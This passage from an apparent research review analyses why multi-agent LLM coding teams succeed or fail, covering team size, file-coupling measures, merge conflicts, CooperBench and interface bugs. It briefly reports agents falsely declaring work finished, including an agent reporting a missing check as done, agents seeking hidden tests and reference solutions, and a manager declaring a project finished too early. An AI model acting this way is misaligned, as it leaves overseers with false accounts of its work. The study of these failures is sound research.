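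Two of the six benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, involve code. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks in areas such as system administration, security and machine learning. Kim and colleagues ran eight models on 20 tasks from each benchmark, so each design had 160 attempts per benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the single agent solved 52.2 percent and a manager with workers solved 50.6 percent, a difference of two or three attempts. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent solved 34.4 percent and the manager with workers solved 27.8 percent, a difference of about eleven attempts. The worst design on SWE-bench Verified solved 44.4 percent. Its agents never communicated, and another agent combined their answers without checking them.

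These results agree with Li and colleagues' finding that workers do not help with small repairs. They are weaker evidence about large projects, because none of the tasks requires a team to build a whole program from parts. The reasoning budget was also small, averaging about 4,800 tokens per attempt.

Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four. They base this on a formula for the number of turns that a team of n agents takes:

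turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while single agents averaged 7.2 in the experiments. But the formula is a fit to averages for five designs with at most four agents, and designs of the same size differed widely. Three agents took 11.4 turns when they worked independently and 26.1 when they debated. The formula therefore reflects how much the agents communicate as well as how many there are.

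In a separate test with up to nine agents, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, a managed team improved little beyond five agents. The published curves aren't labeled with a benchmark, so they are a poor guide to team size for coding.

Kim and colleagues also propose that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The SWE-bench Verified results fit this rule, but the STORM results do not, because STORM improved on a single agent that already passed an average of 66.4 percent of the tests. The rule may suit small tasks that an agent either solves or fails. A large program can pass most of its tests and still lack whole modules, which leaves work for a team to divide. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakens when Kim and colleagues account for similarity among results from the same benchmark.

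Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested a wider range of team sizes, using between 1 and 32 agents to build eight applications, including an online shop and a library management system. Total token use rose with the number of agents, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. Wu and colleagues call this low point the optimal population, but tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the program, so a team of eight may not produce the best one.

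Tokens per agent fall at first partly because the calculation divides the tokens used by the product manager, architect and project manager among more engineers as the team grows. If those three roles used 80,000 tokens and each engineer used 10,000, the figure would drop from 90,000 with one engineer to 20,000 with eight, although no engineer had become more efficient. The rise beyond eight is more informative because it means the agents added after that point increased the total by more than the existing average per agent.

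### Do larger teams usually do worse?

Liu and colleagues report as a common finding that earlier systems perform worse as they add agents, but neither of the two sources they cite supports so general a claim. In the first, by Geng and Neubig, the score on one benchmark rose at four workers, then fell at eight. The second is Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post about experiments at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

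Lin first let agents of equal status choose their own tasks and record them in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents completed only as much work as two or three should have. Amdahl's formula predicts that speed-up for twenty workers if between 30 and 47 percent of the work must run in order. The post gives no scores for different team sizes, so it is evidence that the team was slow but not that its program was worse. The delay came from the lock, whereas Liu and colleagues blame coupling between sub-tasks.

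Lin then replaced the lock with a rule that, much like STORM's, rejected outdated changes to the shared file. This was more reliable, but the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Lin made more progress by separating planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. Hundreds of workers could then run at once. Lin's account is cited for the claim that adding agents hurts, but the final team was much larger than the one that failed.

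Lin's fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026), describes how the manager became the next bottleneck. At one stage, a single agent planned the project, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It sometimes stopped running workers, did their work itself, or declared the project finished too early. In the final design, a planner can hand part of the project to another planner, which can do the same. Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. CAID and STORM each rely on one manager, so their scores may level off at a certain number of agents because of that arrangement, not because of a limit on parallel coding in general.

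### Runs with sixteen agents or more

Lin's main test was to build a web browser from scratch with hundreds of agents. The run showed that this many agents can keep working on one project, and it revealed what slowed them down. It can't show whether they did better than ten would have, because nobody built the same browser with fewer agents on the same budget.

The agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin's posts mention hundreds of workers, but Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that the number peaked at about 2,000 agents. The commit rate peaked at about 1,000 per hour. The project has nearly 30,000 commits, so even if all of them came from that week, the average would be under 180 per hour. Commits are also a poor measure of progress, because some only repair what others broke.

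At first, Lin required the code to be correct before every commit. A single typo could then stop the whole system, as many agents rushed to fix the same mistake and interfered with one another. The agents got more done when Lin tolerated a small, steady number of errors, though someone then has to repair the program before release. Lin describes the agents' work as almost entirely runnable, but did not intend the browser for outside use.

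Compiling the program was another bottleneck, because hundreds of agents doing it at once overloaded the disk. In a later run, the agents split the program into many self-contained packages, and the system then worked several times faster. A project's structure can therefore limit how many agents are useful, even when their edits don't conflict.

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), gives a first-hand account of the compiler experiment at Anthropic. Sixteen agents with no manager wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. According to the UT Austin slides, each agent worked in its own copy of the repository and claimed a task by committing a small text file to the shared version. If two agents claimed the same task, git exposed the conflict and the second had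 to try again. The claims served the same purpose as Cursor's lock, but no agent had to hold a lock while others waited.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to the UT Austin slides, the programs the compiler produces are less efficient than those from GCC with optimisation turned off. The result also depended heavily on the model. Carlini found that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites. We cannot tell how much the other fifteen agents contributed without a single-agent run using the same model and budget.

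The Linux bug described earlier is more useful evidence because the team stayed at sixteen agents while the division of work changed. The agents were stuck until GCC compiled most of the files.

Using GCC in this way reveals bugs that make a single file fail by itself. It can miss a bug that appears only when the new compiler compiles two particular files together, because each file works when GCC compiles the other. The UT Austin slides therefore recommend also testing pairs of files, including pairs assigned to different agents.

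## Measuring file coupling and what it predicts

Liu and colleagues blame file coupling for the trouble larger teams run into. Testing that explanation requires a number for how coupled two sub-tasks are, preferably one available before the team starts work. Researchers have used several such numbers, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### Measures of coupling

The simplest measure counts the files that two workers have in common. Liu and colleagues define a worker's access set as the files it must read or change. If one worker needs `storage.py`, `currency.py` and `settings.py`, and another needs `report.py` and `storage.py`, they share one file out of four, an overlap of 25 percent. A stricter count, in line with the UT Austin test for independence, includes only shared files that at least one of the two workers writes. Nobody knows the complete access sets until the run is over,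 because workers open files the manager did not foresee.

First-round overlap is the share of tasks in the first batch that include a file also assigned to another task. It is available as soon as the manager assigns the work. If the manager hands out eight tasks and two of them include `utils.py`, the first-round overlap is 25 percent. This measure misses dependencies between different files. In STORM runs with up to four workers, 91.4 percent of tasks covered a single file and only 21.7 percent overlapped with another task, but half showed signs of depending on other files.

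Yang and colleagues measure how strongly one file depends on another. Their system, Co-Coder, divides a project among agents, and it needs these figures before any code exists. A language model first drafts a plan that lists each file's imports, classes and functions. For every pair of files linked by an import, Co-Coder then compares the names they share:

strength = 10 × (s₁ · s₂) / (|s₁| |s₂|)

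Here s₁ and s₂ are the two files' lists, each with one number for every name in the project. The number is 2 if the file defines the name, 1 if it uses the name as the type of a function's input, and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 0 when the files share no names and 1 when their lists are proportional. Suppose `storage.py` defines `load` and a type called `SalesTable`, while `report.py` defines `Report` and has a function that takes a `SalesTable`. With the names in the order `load`, `SalesTable`, `Report`, the lists are (2, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2), so the strength is 10 × 2 / (√8 × √5), or about 3.2.

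The formula can give an important dependency a low strength. It ignores function calls, so if `report.py` only called `load`, the link would get the minimum strength of 0.1, even though a change to `load` broke the program in the earlier example. The formula also divides by the length of the lists, which lowers the strength for large files. If `storage.py` defined eight more functions that `report.py` never used, the strength would drop from 3.2 to 1.4, although `report.py` would depend on `storage.py` just as much.

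Cut weight is the sum of these strengths over all links between files that belong to different workers. Suppose `report.py` and `storage.py` have a link of strength 3.2, `storage.py` and `currency.py` have one of 2.0, and `report.py` and `settings.py` have one of 0.1. If one worker gets `storage.py` and `currency.py` and the other gets `report.py` and `settings.py`, only the strongest link is cut, and the cut weight is 3.2. If one worker gets `storage.py` and `report.py` and the other gets `currency.py` and `settings.py`, the two weaker links are cut, and the cut weight is 2.1.

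Edge density is the number of arrows in the project's dependency graph divided by the number of files, or |E|/|V|. In Yang and colleagues' graph, pyjwt has 27 arrows among 12 files, a density of 2.25. The density stays the same however the manager divides the files, so it can't show whether one division is better than another.

Density also doesn't measure how the dependencies are arranged. In the most serial condition of an experiment in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), 16 of the 20 tasks form a single chain, which gives 15 dependencies and a density of 0.75. If the tasks take equally long, no team can finish more than 1.25 times as fast as one worker, because those 16 tasks must be done in order. If 15 tasks all depended on one common task instead, the density would still be 0.75, but the longest chain would have only two tasks,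 and a team could finish up to ten times as fast as one worker.

*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) uses a yes-or-no test from distributed systems theory instead of a number. Workers must coordinate if new information can overturn a conclusion one of them has already reached. A worker that adds a new export format cannot make a colleague's finished code wrong, so the two can work independently. But if a worker checks that nobody else calls `load` and then changes it, the two must coordinate, because the colleague may add a call after the check.

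### What an import graph misses

Most of these measures rely on files, imports or named types, but many dependencies don't appear in any of these. For example, if `load` returns whole euros, every report, every test with an expected total and every sentence about currency in the documentation has to agree with that. A program may also depend on a value in a settings file that it looks up only while running.

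*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a coupled-fact graph. Its nodes are individual facts, such as a function's name, a configuration value, a test's expectation or a rule in a style guide. Two facts are linked if relying on or changing one requires the other to stay consistent with it. The paper defines an edit's coherence debt as the number of required facts that the agent neither has in its conversation nor remembers from training. If an edit needs five facts, and the agent has read three and remembers a fourth, the debt is 1. A worker starts with an empty conversation, so dividing a task can increase the debt if the manager has a fact and does not pass it on.

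In real projects nobody has a complete list of these facts. To check how many links an import graph finds, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote small programs with 40 known dependencies each. Treating every import as a link in both directions found 16 of the 40, along with 24 false links. Counting imports in one direction removed all the false links but still found only 16. Matching every name that an edit used found all 40, but listed them among about 1,000 candidates. An import graph can therefore miss most of the coupling. These results can't be used to estimate how much it misses in ordinary code, because the researchers deliberately built most of the dependencies around numbers that the agent had to copy by hand instead of importing.

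They also removed some of the required numbers to see how many more tests would fail. A program had eight such numbers, and four tests depended on each number. With two, four, six or eight numbers missing, the median run passed 24, 16, 8 and 0 of the 32 tests, exactly four fewer per missing number. This supports adding up the separate dependencies, as cut weight does, but only for facts that affect separate parts of a program. In many programs, for example, one wrong name in a file that everything imports makes every test fail.

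Coupling to a well-known library may do little harm because the model has already learned how the library behaves. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest this as one reason why a related measure failed to predict success on SWE-bench Verified. They calculated how many of a file's import neighbours the agent had read shortly before editing it. Given one successful and one failed run from the same setup, the measure identified the successful one 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. They also suggest that imports may be a poor guide to what a particular repair depends on.

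### Coupling and the worktree team

Liu and colleagues' experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 provide the most direct evidence that coupling determines whether a team helps. The researchers sorted repositories into three groups by coupling and reported STORM's score in each group, along with its lead over a single agent and over the worktree team. Subtracting each lead from STORM's score gives the other two scores.

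| Coupling | Single agent | Worktree team | STORM | Worktree team minus single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.7 | 82.1 | 97.7 | +4.4 |
| Medium | 81.6 | 89.0 | 94.4 | +7.4 |
| High | 59.5 | 36.3 | 70.9 | −23.2 |

The worktree team did slightly better than the single agent at low and medium coupling but much worse at high coupling, as one would expect if workers who can't see each other's edits make incompatible choices. STORM's workers, who can see each other's edits, beat the single agent in all three groups, although their lead shrank from 20.0 points to 11.4.

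However, the grouping partly depends on the outcome it is supposed to predict. Liu and colleagues' coupling score combines overlap between tasks, signs of dependencies, the number of files per task and evidence of rejected work. Rejections are a sign that a run is going badly, so a repository can end up in the high-coupling group because the agents struggled with it. In that case, the group's low score is to be expected. The coupling score also depends on how the manager divided the files, since that affects the overlap between tasks. A score based only on the repository's code would avoid both problems.

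The three groups don't match the overall results either. The single agent averaged 66.4 over all 16 libraries, which would require the high-coupling group to make up 62 to 69 percent of the total. The worktree team would then average about 53, but it averaged 63.8. The groups must therefore come from a different selection of runs or repositories, and Liu and colleagues do not say how many each group contains.

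Their results for individual libraries suggest a different pattern. With Sonnet, the worktree team scored more than 23 points below the single agent on only two libraries, chardet and pyjwt, where scores fell from nearly 100 percent to 0.3 and 5.8 percent. The team beat the single agent by 61 points on marshmallow and 28 on imapclient, which Liu and colleagues describe as having heavy dependencies between files.

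If coupling within a library caused these collapses, the same libraries should collapse with other models, but only chardet collapsed with more than one. The single agent passed at least 90 percent of the tests and the worktree team less than 10 percent for two libraries with Sonnet (chardet and pyjwt), three with Qwen 3.6 Plus (imapclient, jinja and parsel) and three with DeepSeek V4 Pro (chardet, deprecated and wcwidth). Liu and colleagues list chardet among the small, self-contained libraries, and the worktree team passed about 90 percent of the tests for pyjwt with both Qwen and DeepSeek. So the collapses probably had more to do with how a particular run divided or merged the work than with the library.

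Edge density doesn't predict the worktree team's losses either. Nine of the 16 libraries are also in CodeProjectEval, so we can compare Yang and colleagues' densities with Liu and colleagues' scores. The correlation between a library's density and the worktree team's advantage over the single agent is −0.12 with Sonnet, 0.29 with Qwen and 0.18 with DeepSeek. If coupling hurt the team, all three should be clearly negative. With only nine libraries, we could detect only a strong relationship, and the densities describe a plan of each library instead of the exact files in Commit0-Lite. But the densities come from a separate study, so they avoid the circularity in the coupling score.

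The single agent's score looks like a better predictor. With Sonnet, the worktree team averaged 26 points less than the single agent on the eight libraries where the single agent scored above 99 percent, and 20 points more on the other eight. Part of this is inevitable, because a team can't improve on a perfect score, and a single agent that was lucky in its only run leaves the team more room to fall behind. The coupling groups show the opposite pattern, since the team fell furthest behind in the group where the single agent was weakest. A convincing test of coupling would have to compare libraries on which the same model does equally well alone.

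First-round overlap has a clearer connection with wasted work. Overlap rose from 21.7 percent with a limit of four workers to 35.1 percent with a limit of eight. Its correlation with the share of rejected work was 0.28 across all runs and 0.78 among runs with a limit of eight. If each of the 16 libraries contributed one run at each limit, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly −0.08 to 0.57 for all runs and 0.46 to 0.92 for runs with a limit of eight. The lower overall correlation suggests that overlap mattered little with four workers, because overlap and rejections were both higher at eight, which should by itself have produced a positive correlation in the pooled runs.

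A manager can see the overlap before any worker starts, so it could use this as a warning of extra cost. The extra cost doesn't necessarily come with a worse program, since STORM's average score still rose slightly between four and eight workers.

### Why denser projects gained more with Co-Coder

Yang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result. Across 16 CodeProjectEval projects, Co-Coder's improvement over a single agent tended to be larger on projects with higher edge density (r = 0.65). They left out two projects on which no setup passed any tests.

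The two results could both be true if the effect of coupling depends on how well the manager divides the work. A denser project has more dependencies between files, so a careless division splits more of them across workers, while a careful one keeps most dependent files with the same worker. Coupling would then hurt careless teams and make a good division more valuable. Yang and colleagues explain their result this way.

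Their data can be used to test this explanation, because they also ran a careless team, with one agent per file and no attempt to keep related files together. If the explanation is right, that team should do worse on denser projects. But across the 14 projects with usable figures, the correlation between density and the careless team's percentage-point gain over the single agent is only 0.04. Co-Coder's lead over the careless team doesn't grow with density either (r = −0.27). Co-Coder did better on all 14 projects, so a careful division does seem to help.

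The correlation of 0.65 also depends on how one measures the gain. Yang and colleagues counted extra tests passed, which favours projects with many tests. For example, pyjwt gained 61 tests and python-hl7 gained 26, but pyjwt has almost three times as many tests, so its gain is 21 percentage points and python-hl7's is 26. Denser projects tend to have more tests (r = 0.56). When the gain is measured in percentage points, its correlation with density falls to −0.08. Without one small project, csvs-to-sqlite, the correlation is 0.43, but 15 projects are too few to distinguish that from chance.

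Even a solid correlation would not explain why density should help a team relative to a single agent, which can't divide the work badly because it does all of it. Dense projects may also be large, and the single agent may lose track of them in a long conversation. The small DevEval projects average about 0.3 arrows per file, and the larger ones in CodeProjectEval about 1.5. Li and colleagues found larger gains on larger implementations, but did not measure coupling. Separating the effect of size from that of density would require projects of equal size with different densities.

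### Splitting one coupled task

Different repositories always differ in more than coupling. Mohammadi and colleagues instead compared two tasks, running each with and without workers. In the coupled task, agents had to move two small web applications to a new version of Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The same renamed functions and changed rules appeared in many files, and 79 tests checked the result. The independent task had 12 modules with one test each, and the modules did not import each other or share any names.

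| Task | Codex, with workers | Codex, one agent | Claude Code, with workers | Claude Code, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Independent | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The Codex results fit the theory, since dividing the work seemed to hurt only where the parts depended on each other. But Codex ran the coupled task only nine times and succeeded in five. If using workers made no difference, there would still be about a 12 percent chance that all three single-agent runs were among those five successes. The Claude Code results add very little evidence. Combining the two products gives 3 successes in 12 runs with workers and 4 in 6 without, and a gap at least that large would also occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. If there had been six single-agent Codex runs instead of three, and all six had succeeded, the probability would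 have been 3 percent, so a slightly larger experiment might have been enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The independent task is also a weak comparison because every setup solved it every time. It may have been so easy that workers could have made the job harder without causing a failure. Workers can still save time on such a task, as Claude Code finished 30 percent sooner with them. Mohammadi and colleagues call these runs exploratory and do not base any main claim on them.

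### Coupling fixed before the run

Experiments that build the coupling into the task give stronger evidence, because the result cannot affect how the coupling is measured. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses 155 pairs of requests. The requests in a pair concern the same repository but go to different agents. In the 85 contradictory pairs, the agents must change the same code in conflicting ways, although a solution that satisfies both requests exists. In the 70 complementary pairs, one agent's code must work with the other's through a shared interface. The researchers tested each pair with known solutions to its two requests. They kept a contradictory pair only if combining the two solutions failed, and a complementary pair only if each solution failed alone and the two worked together.

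The type of coupling seems to predict how much the success rate falls when two agents replace one. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 62 percent of the contradictory pairs and 86 percent of the complementary ones. Two agents working at the same time, neither aware of the other, solved 16 and 57 percent. The success rate fell by 46 points where edits clashed and by 29 where the agents only had to share an interface. With about 80 pairs of each type, the 17-point difference between those drops has a standard error of roughly 10. Three open-weight models showed a similar difference, with average drops of 41 and 19 points.

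The experiment has no uncoupled pairs, so it can't show that the loss would disappear without coupling. It also changes what each agent knows along with the number of agents. The single agent knew both requests, while each of the two agents knew only its own and had no manager to tell it about the other. Two agents still solved only about half of the pairs when they took turns on the same files, so some of the loss comes from dividing the information. A manager that knows the whole task could avoid part of that loss.

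*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether task difficulty could explain such losses. The benchmark has more than 600 tasks in which two agents add different, potentially conflicting features to the same library. Success rates were on average 30 percent lower when two agents worked together than when one agent did both parts. The gap appeared at every level of difficulty, so hard tasks alone can't account for it. But because all the tasks involve potential conflicts, the benchmark doesn't show how the loss changes with the amount of coupling.

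There is also a theoretical argument that coupling limits what a team can achieve. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Pan and Luo (2026) derived an upper limit on a team's success from a cut through the graph of a task's constraints. A manager could use such a limit to recognize a hopeless division of the task. It would not predict how well a team does below the limit, since a team can also fail for reasons unrelated to the cut.

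*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) comes closest to varying how the work is divided while keeping the program the same. It also tests whether coupling predicts how much agents communicate, using small Python tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, a single specification was split into four parts, so every agent needed information from all the others. In another, four processing steps formed a chain, and each agent only had to agree with its neighbours. With four agents, each exchanged repeated messages with an average of 2.92 others in the first task and 1.57 in the chain, close to the 3 and 1.5 predicted by the tasks' structure. The amount of communication therefore matched the number of coupled pairs, not the total number of pairs in Brooks's formula. This did not hold in a longer chain with sixteen agents, which mostly used files and messages to the whole group.

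For the longer chains, the researchers gave each agent an equal block of consecutive steps, so doubling the number of agents cut more links without changing the program.

| Chain | Agents | Links between agents | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 2 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
| 8 steps | 4 | 3 | 9 of 10 |
| 8 steps | 8 | 7 | 0 of 10 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 | 20 of 20 |

The drop from nine successes to none is far too large to be chance, and neither the size nor the difficulty of the program changed. But the number of links between agents does not predict failure, because the sixteen-agent teams had twice as many links and always succeeded. All ten failures came from one link. Step 7 of the shorter chain calculates tax and step 8 prints the invoice, and both have to use the same rule for when to round the amounts. With two or four agents, the same agent wrote both steps. With eight, different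 agents wrote them and never agreed on the rule.

The perfect score on the longer chain calls for some caution because the agents in these runs could reach the hidden tests and a reference solution. Teams often looked for them, which may have helped some pass. This access cannot explain why the eight-agent teams failed. Team size could still have played a part, and a run with seven agents, one of which owned both steps 7 and 8, would settle whether it did.

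Edge density would give the rounding link the same weight as any other, and a cut weight based on shared names could easily give it a low one. A manager dividing a project can best use these measures to find links that deserve attention, but still has to read the specification to see which links require two workers to make the same decision.

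## How parallel work on coupled files goes wrong

When sub-tasks are coupled, failures can occur while workers are editing, when the manager merges their code, or after the merged program has passed its first tests. The failures below follow that order.

### Outdated readings and overwritten files

A worker often reads a file several minutes before it edits or uses it. If another worker changes the file in between, the first worker's conversation still holds the old version. In one case recorded by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was rebuilding clog-cli, a program that writes changelogs, and two workers kept their test files in the same temporary folder, `/tmp/t1`. The worker on Markdown output created its files, then the worker on JSON output deleted the folder and replaced it with its own. The Markdown worker went on testing with the wrong files. In another case, a worker replaced the machine's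 copy of git, and later commands in the same run used the altered version. Separate worktrees would not have prevented either problem, because the folder and the git program were outside the repository.

An observer can detect this failure by checking timestamps for a file that changed after a worker last read it and before that worker next used it. The worker may see only that a test result has changed, although it edited nothing.

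An overwrite does more damage because one agent's version replaces another's. In a RepoZero task, Codex's manager had written and built `test5.rs` and the modules it needed. A worker then replaced `test5.rs` and the build configuration with versions that assumed a different set of modules. The manager noticed and had to reconcile the two designs. The final program passed the official test, so the overwrite added work but didn't lower the score. The sign of an overwrite is a file that no longer matches what its author last wrote. If the author has already reported the work as finished, that report describes code that has since been replaced.

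### Merge conflicts

Workers in separate worktrees get merge conflicts instead of overwrites. These are the easiest failures to recognise, because git lists the files and marks the conflicting lines, but they can still ruin a run. In one of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a team took over a single agent's code for delta, a program that displays differences between files. After two and a half hours, the team's version passed 747 of 949 tests. The team then merged a worker's commit into the 7,455-line main source file and left git's conflict markers in the code. The program no longer built, so its final score was zero.

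Two studies measured how often agents' edits conflict in real projects on GitHub, where agents and developers propose changes as pull requests that maintainers can merge or reject. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked for pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open in the same repository at the same time. They tried to merge one pair from each repository, so that a few busy projects could not dominate the result. Conflicts occurred in 19.8 percent of the 601 pairs written by the same product and 41.7 percent of the 115 pairs written by different products, such as Cursor and Codex.

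Most of these conflicts were competing edits to the same part of a file. In 26.8 percent, one pull request changed a file that the other deleted, and in 15.1 percent, both created the same file with different contents. Resolving either of these last two kinds is harder than combining a few lines because the agent has to decide which design the project should follow.

These rates are only a rough guide to what a manager should expect. The two pull requests in a pair were not necessarily parts of one planned task, and some may have been rival attempts at the same change. The method also counts some conflicts that neither pull request caused. If one started from a newer version of the project, its branch includes changes that others had merged in the meantime, and these can conflict with the older pull request. The higher rate for different products comes from only 115 repositories, which may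 differ from the rest in other ways.

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) merged each of 107,026 agent pull requests with the main version of its project and found conflicts in 27.67 percent. But they included only pull requests that nobody had merged before the study, and these are more likely to have conflicts. The 29,609 conflicting ones are about 3 percent of the 932,791 agent pull requests in the original dataset. The rate for all agent pull requests is probably between those two percentages, since someone may have resolved conflicts in the merged ones before merging them.

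In the same data, the risk of conflict rose quickly with the size of the edit. Pull requests that changed about two lines conflicted 9.9 percent of the time, compared with nearly 30 percent for those that changed about 25 lines. A worker on a large project usually writes far more than 25 lines, though often in files that nobody else is editing.

### CooperBench: two agents, one feature each

Edits that merge cleanly can still be wrong, and the CooperBench experiments by Khatua and colleagues show how large the gap between clean merges and correct code can be. They started from 34 real changes to 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. For each change, they wrote related features that developers might want at the same time, which gave pools of 2 to 12 features. To show that the features in a pool are compatible, they also wrote a single solution that implements all of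 them and passes all the tests. Any two features from a pool form a task, for a total of 652 tasks. The features in a pool affect the same logic, and in 77.3 percent of the tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict.

Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the library, but it can message the other agent at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their edits, and a small language model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

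With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the single agent's rate. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Letting the agents message each other did not significantly change their success rate, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. It did reduce merge conflicts for four of the five models. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents used messages to agree on where each would edit, but often not on what the code should do. In one failed run, two agents agreed on which lines to edit but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Early planning helped avoid merge conflicts, which occurred in 29.4 percent of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5 percent otherwise. Agents that plan early may also be better in other ways, but the difference appeared in seven of eight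 difficulty groups.

In a small test with more agents, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds a feature that also has to work. If features succeed independently, the two-agent result implies that each succeeds about 83 percent of the time, so three agents would succeed 57 percent of the time and four agents 47 percent. The actual rates were lower, so the extra agents probably also interfered with the others' work.

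The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have noticed, because it had no access to the other agent's copy. An observer can detect a broken promise by comparing the agents' messages with the merged code. In the remaining 26 percent, the main problem was a failure to share information or answer a question. With 50 runs, these shares are approximate, but they suggest that more messages alone would not prevent most failures.

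Later results are mixed. In a report on the full dataset, CooperBench (2026) compared a single agent with several kinds of team:

| Setup | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents sharing work through git | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| Team with a leader, task list and shared notes | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |
| The same team without its protocol | 403 of 651 (62%) | 4 min 6 s |

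Two agents connected only by git scored 5 points lower than a single agent, while teams with a leader scored higher. Working in parallel saved a median of only 24 seconds, and teams with a leader took longer than the single agent.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared setups that used the same model on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent solved 26 tasks, and two ordinary agents solved fewer. Two agents using Relic, a system that turns a team's recurring problems into enforced rules, solved 28. The two-task difference between Relic and the single agent could easily be chance.

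Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks from their full-benchmark results because the tasks were broken. If no agent can solve a broken task, the percentages in the table are too low. The single agent's 362 successes, for instance, would be 77 percent of the 469 working tasks. The setups would probably rank the same, since they all attempted nearly the same tasks.

### Mismatches at a shared interface

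Git does not detect semantic conflicts, so they usually first show up when code that passed its tests separately fails after being combined. In a Kimi Code run that rebuilt the Python library python-fsutil, one worker wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number. Another worker wrote tests that expected text such as "755", and some of its other tests assumed function signatures that did not match the code. The first test run on the combined code produced nine failures, which the manager had to sort out. The mistake took little work to fix because the team's tests covered both sides of the interface.

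A similar mistake took longer to fix when a GPT-6.1 Sol team rebuilt solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. One worker called another worker's module with an argument the module did not accept. The call made 34 hidden tests fail, and a third worker repaired it 80 minutes later. This is the same kind of error as the call to `load` in the first section. Xu and colleagues classify such an error as a build conflict when the merged code fails to compile.

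An interface also includes how long a call takes. When a GPT-6.1 Sol team rebuilt quinn, a networking library, one worker added a client module that made every client call wait 30 seconds. The delay affected 91 tests, 37 of which passed when the researchers reran them individually. The team scored 68.4 and a single agent scored 96.7, though the team had also stopped before implementing data transfer. Unexplained timeouts across many features can also be a sign of an interface fault.

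### Interfaces nobody owns

Workers can also do everything they were asked and still leave a gap between their parts. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The manager wrote the core, which runs Lua code, and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a worker. The libraries for debugging and for coroutines (functions that can pause and resume) need access to the core's call stack, the record of which functions are running. No agent provided that access. The manager had divided the work by library, and the missing part belonged partly to the core and partly to those two libraries.

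The team passed 90.1 percent of the tests and a single agent passed 94.5 percent. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 needed the call stack. The team's libraries passed a few tests that the single agent's code failed, so dividing the work had some benefit. Each setup was run only once. The team worked for two hours and the single agent for four, so a longer team run might have filled the gap. The program also loads the debugging library by name, so the library's absence did not stop the build and nobody noticed it.

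Sometimes the manager leaves a whole module unassigned. When Kimi Code rebuilt the Python package verifiers, the manager gave its five workers the parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments, a mock client and some smaller parts, but it assigned nobody the core module that defines what an environment is. One worker reported that it could not test its code end to end because those definitions were missing. The team submitted the package anyway, and it passed none of the official tests.

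A report like that worker's is the clearest warning. The manager should also check who is supposed to write a function or class if several workers use it but nobody's assignment includes it, or if a worker tests against a stand-in for it that nobody later replaces.

### Integration edits that break other features

Once the parts are connected, a single edit can break features unrelated to its purpose. Lyu and colleagues use the term "coupling break" for an edit to code that every input passes through that makes the program reject valid inputs for other features. The edit usually adds an error check. They studied long runs in which agents had to keep working after declaring the task done, and traced sudden losses of passing tests to particular edits. Coupling breaks made up 15 of the 22 breaks they could explain in team runs, and 15 of the 27 in single-agent runs.

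Coupled code can therefore break even when one agent writes all of it. Only 6 of the 15 coupling breaks in team runs came from editing or calling a worker's code. Those six accounted for 20 of the 359 tests that teams passed at some point but later failed and never passed again.

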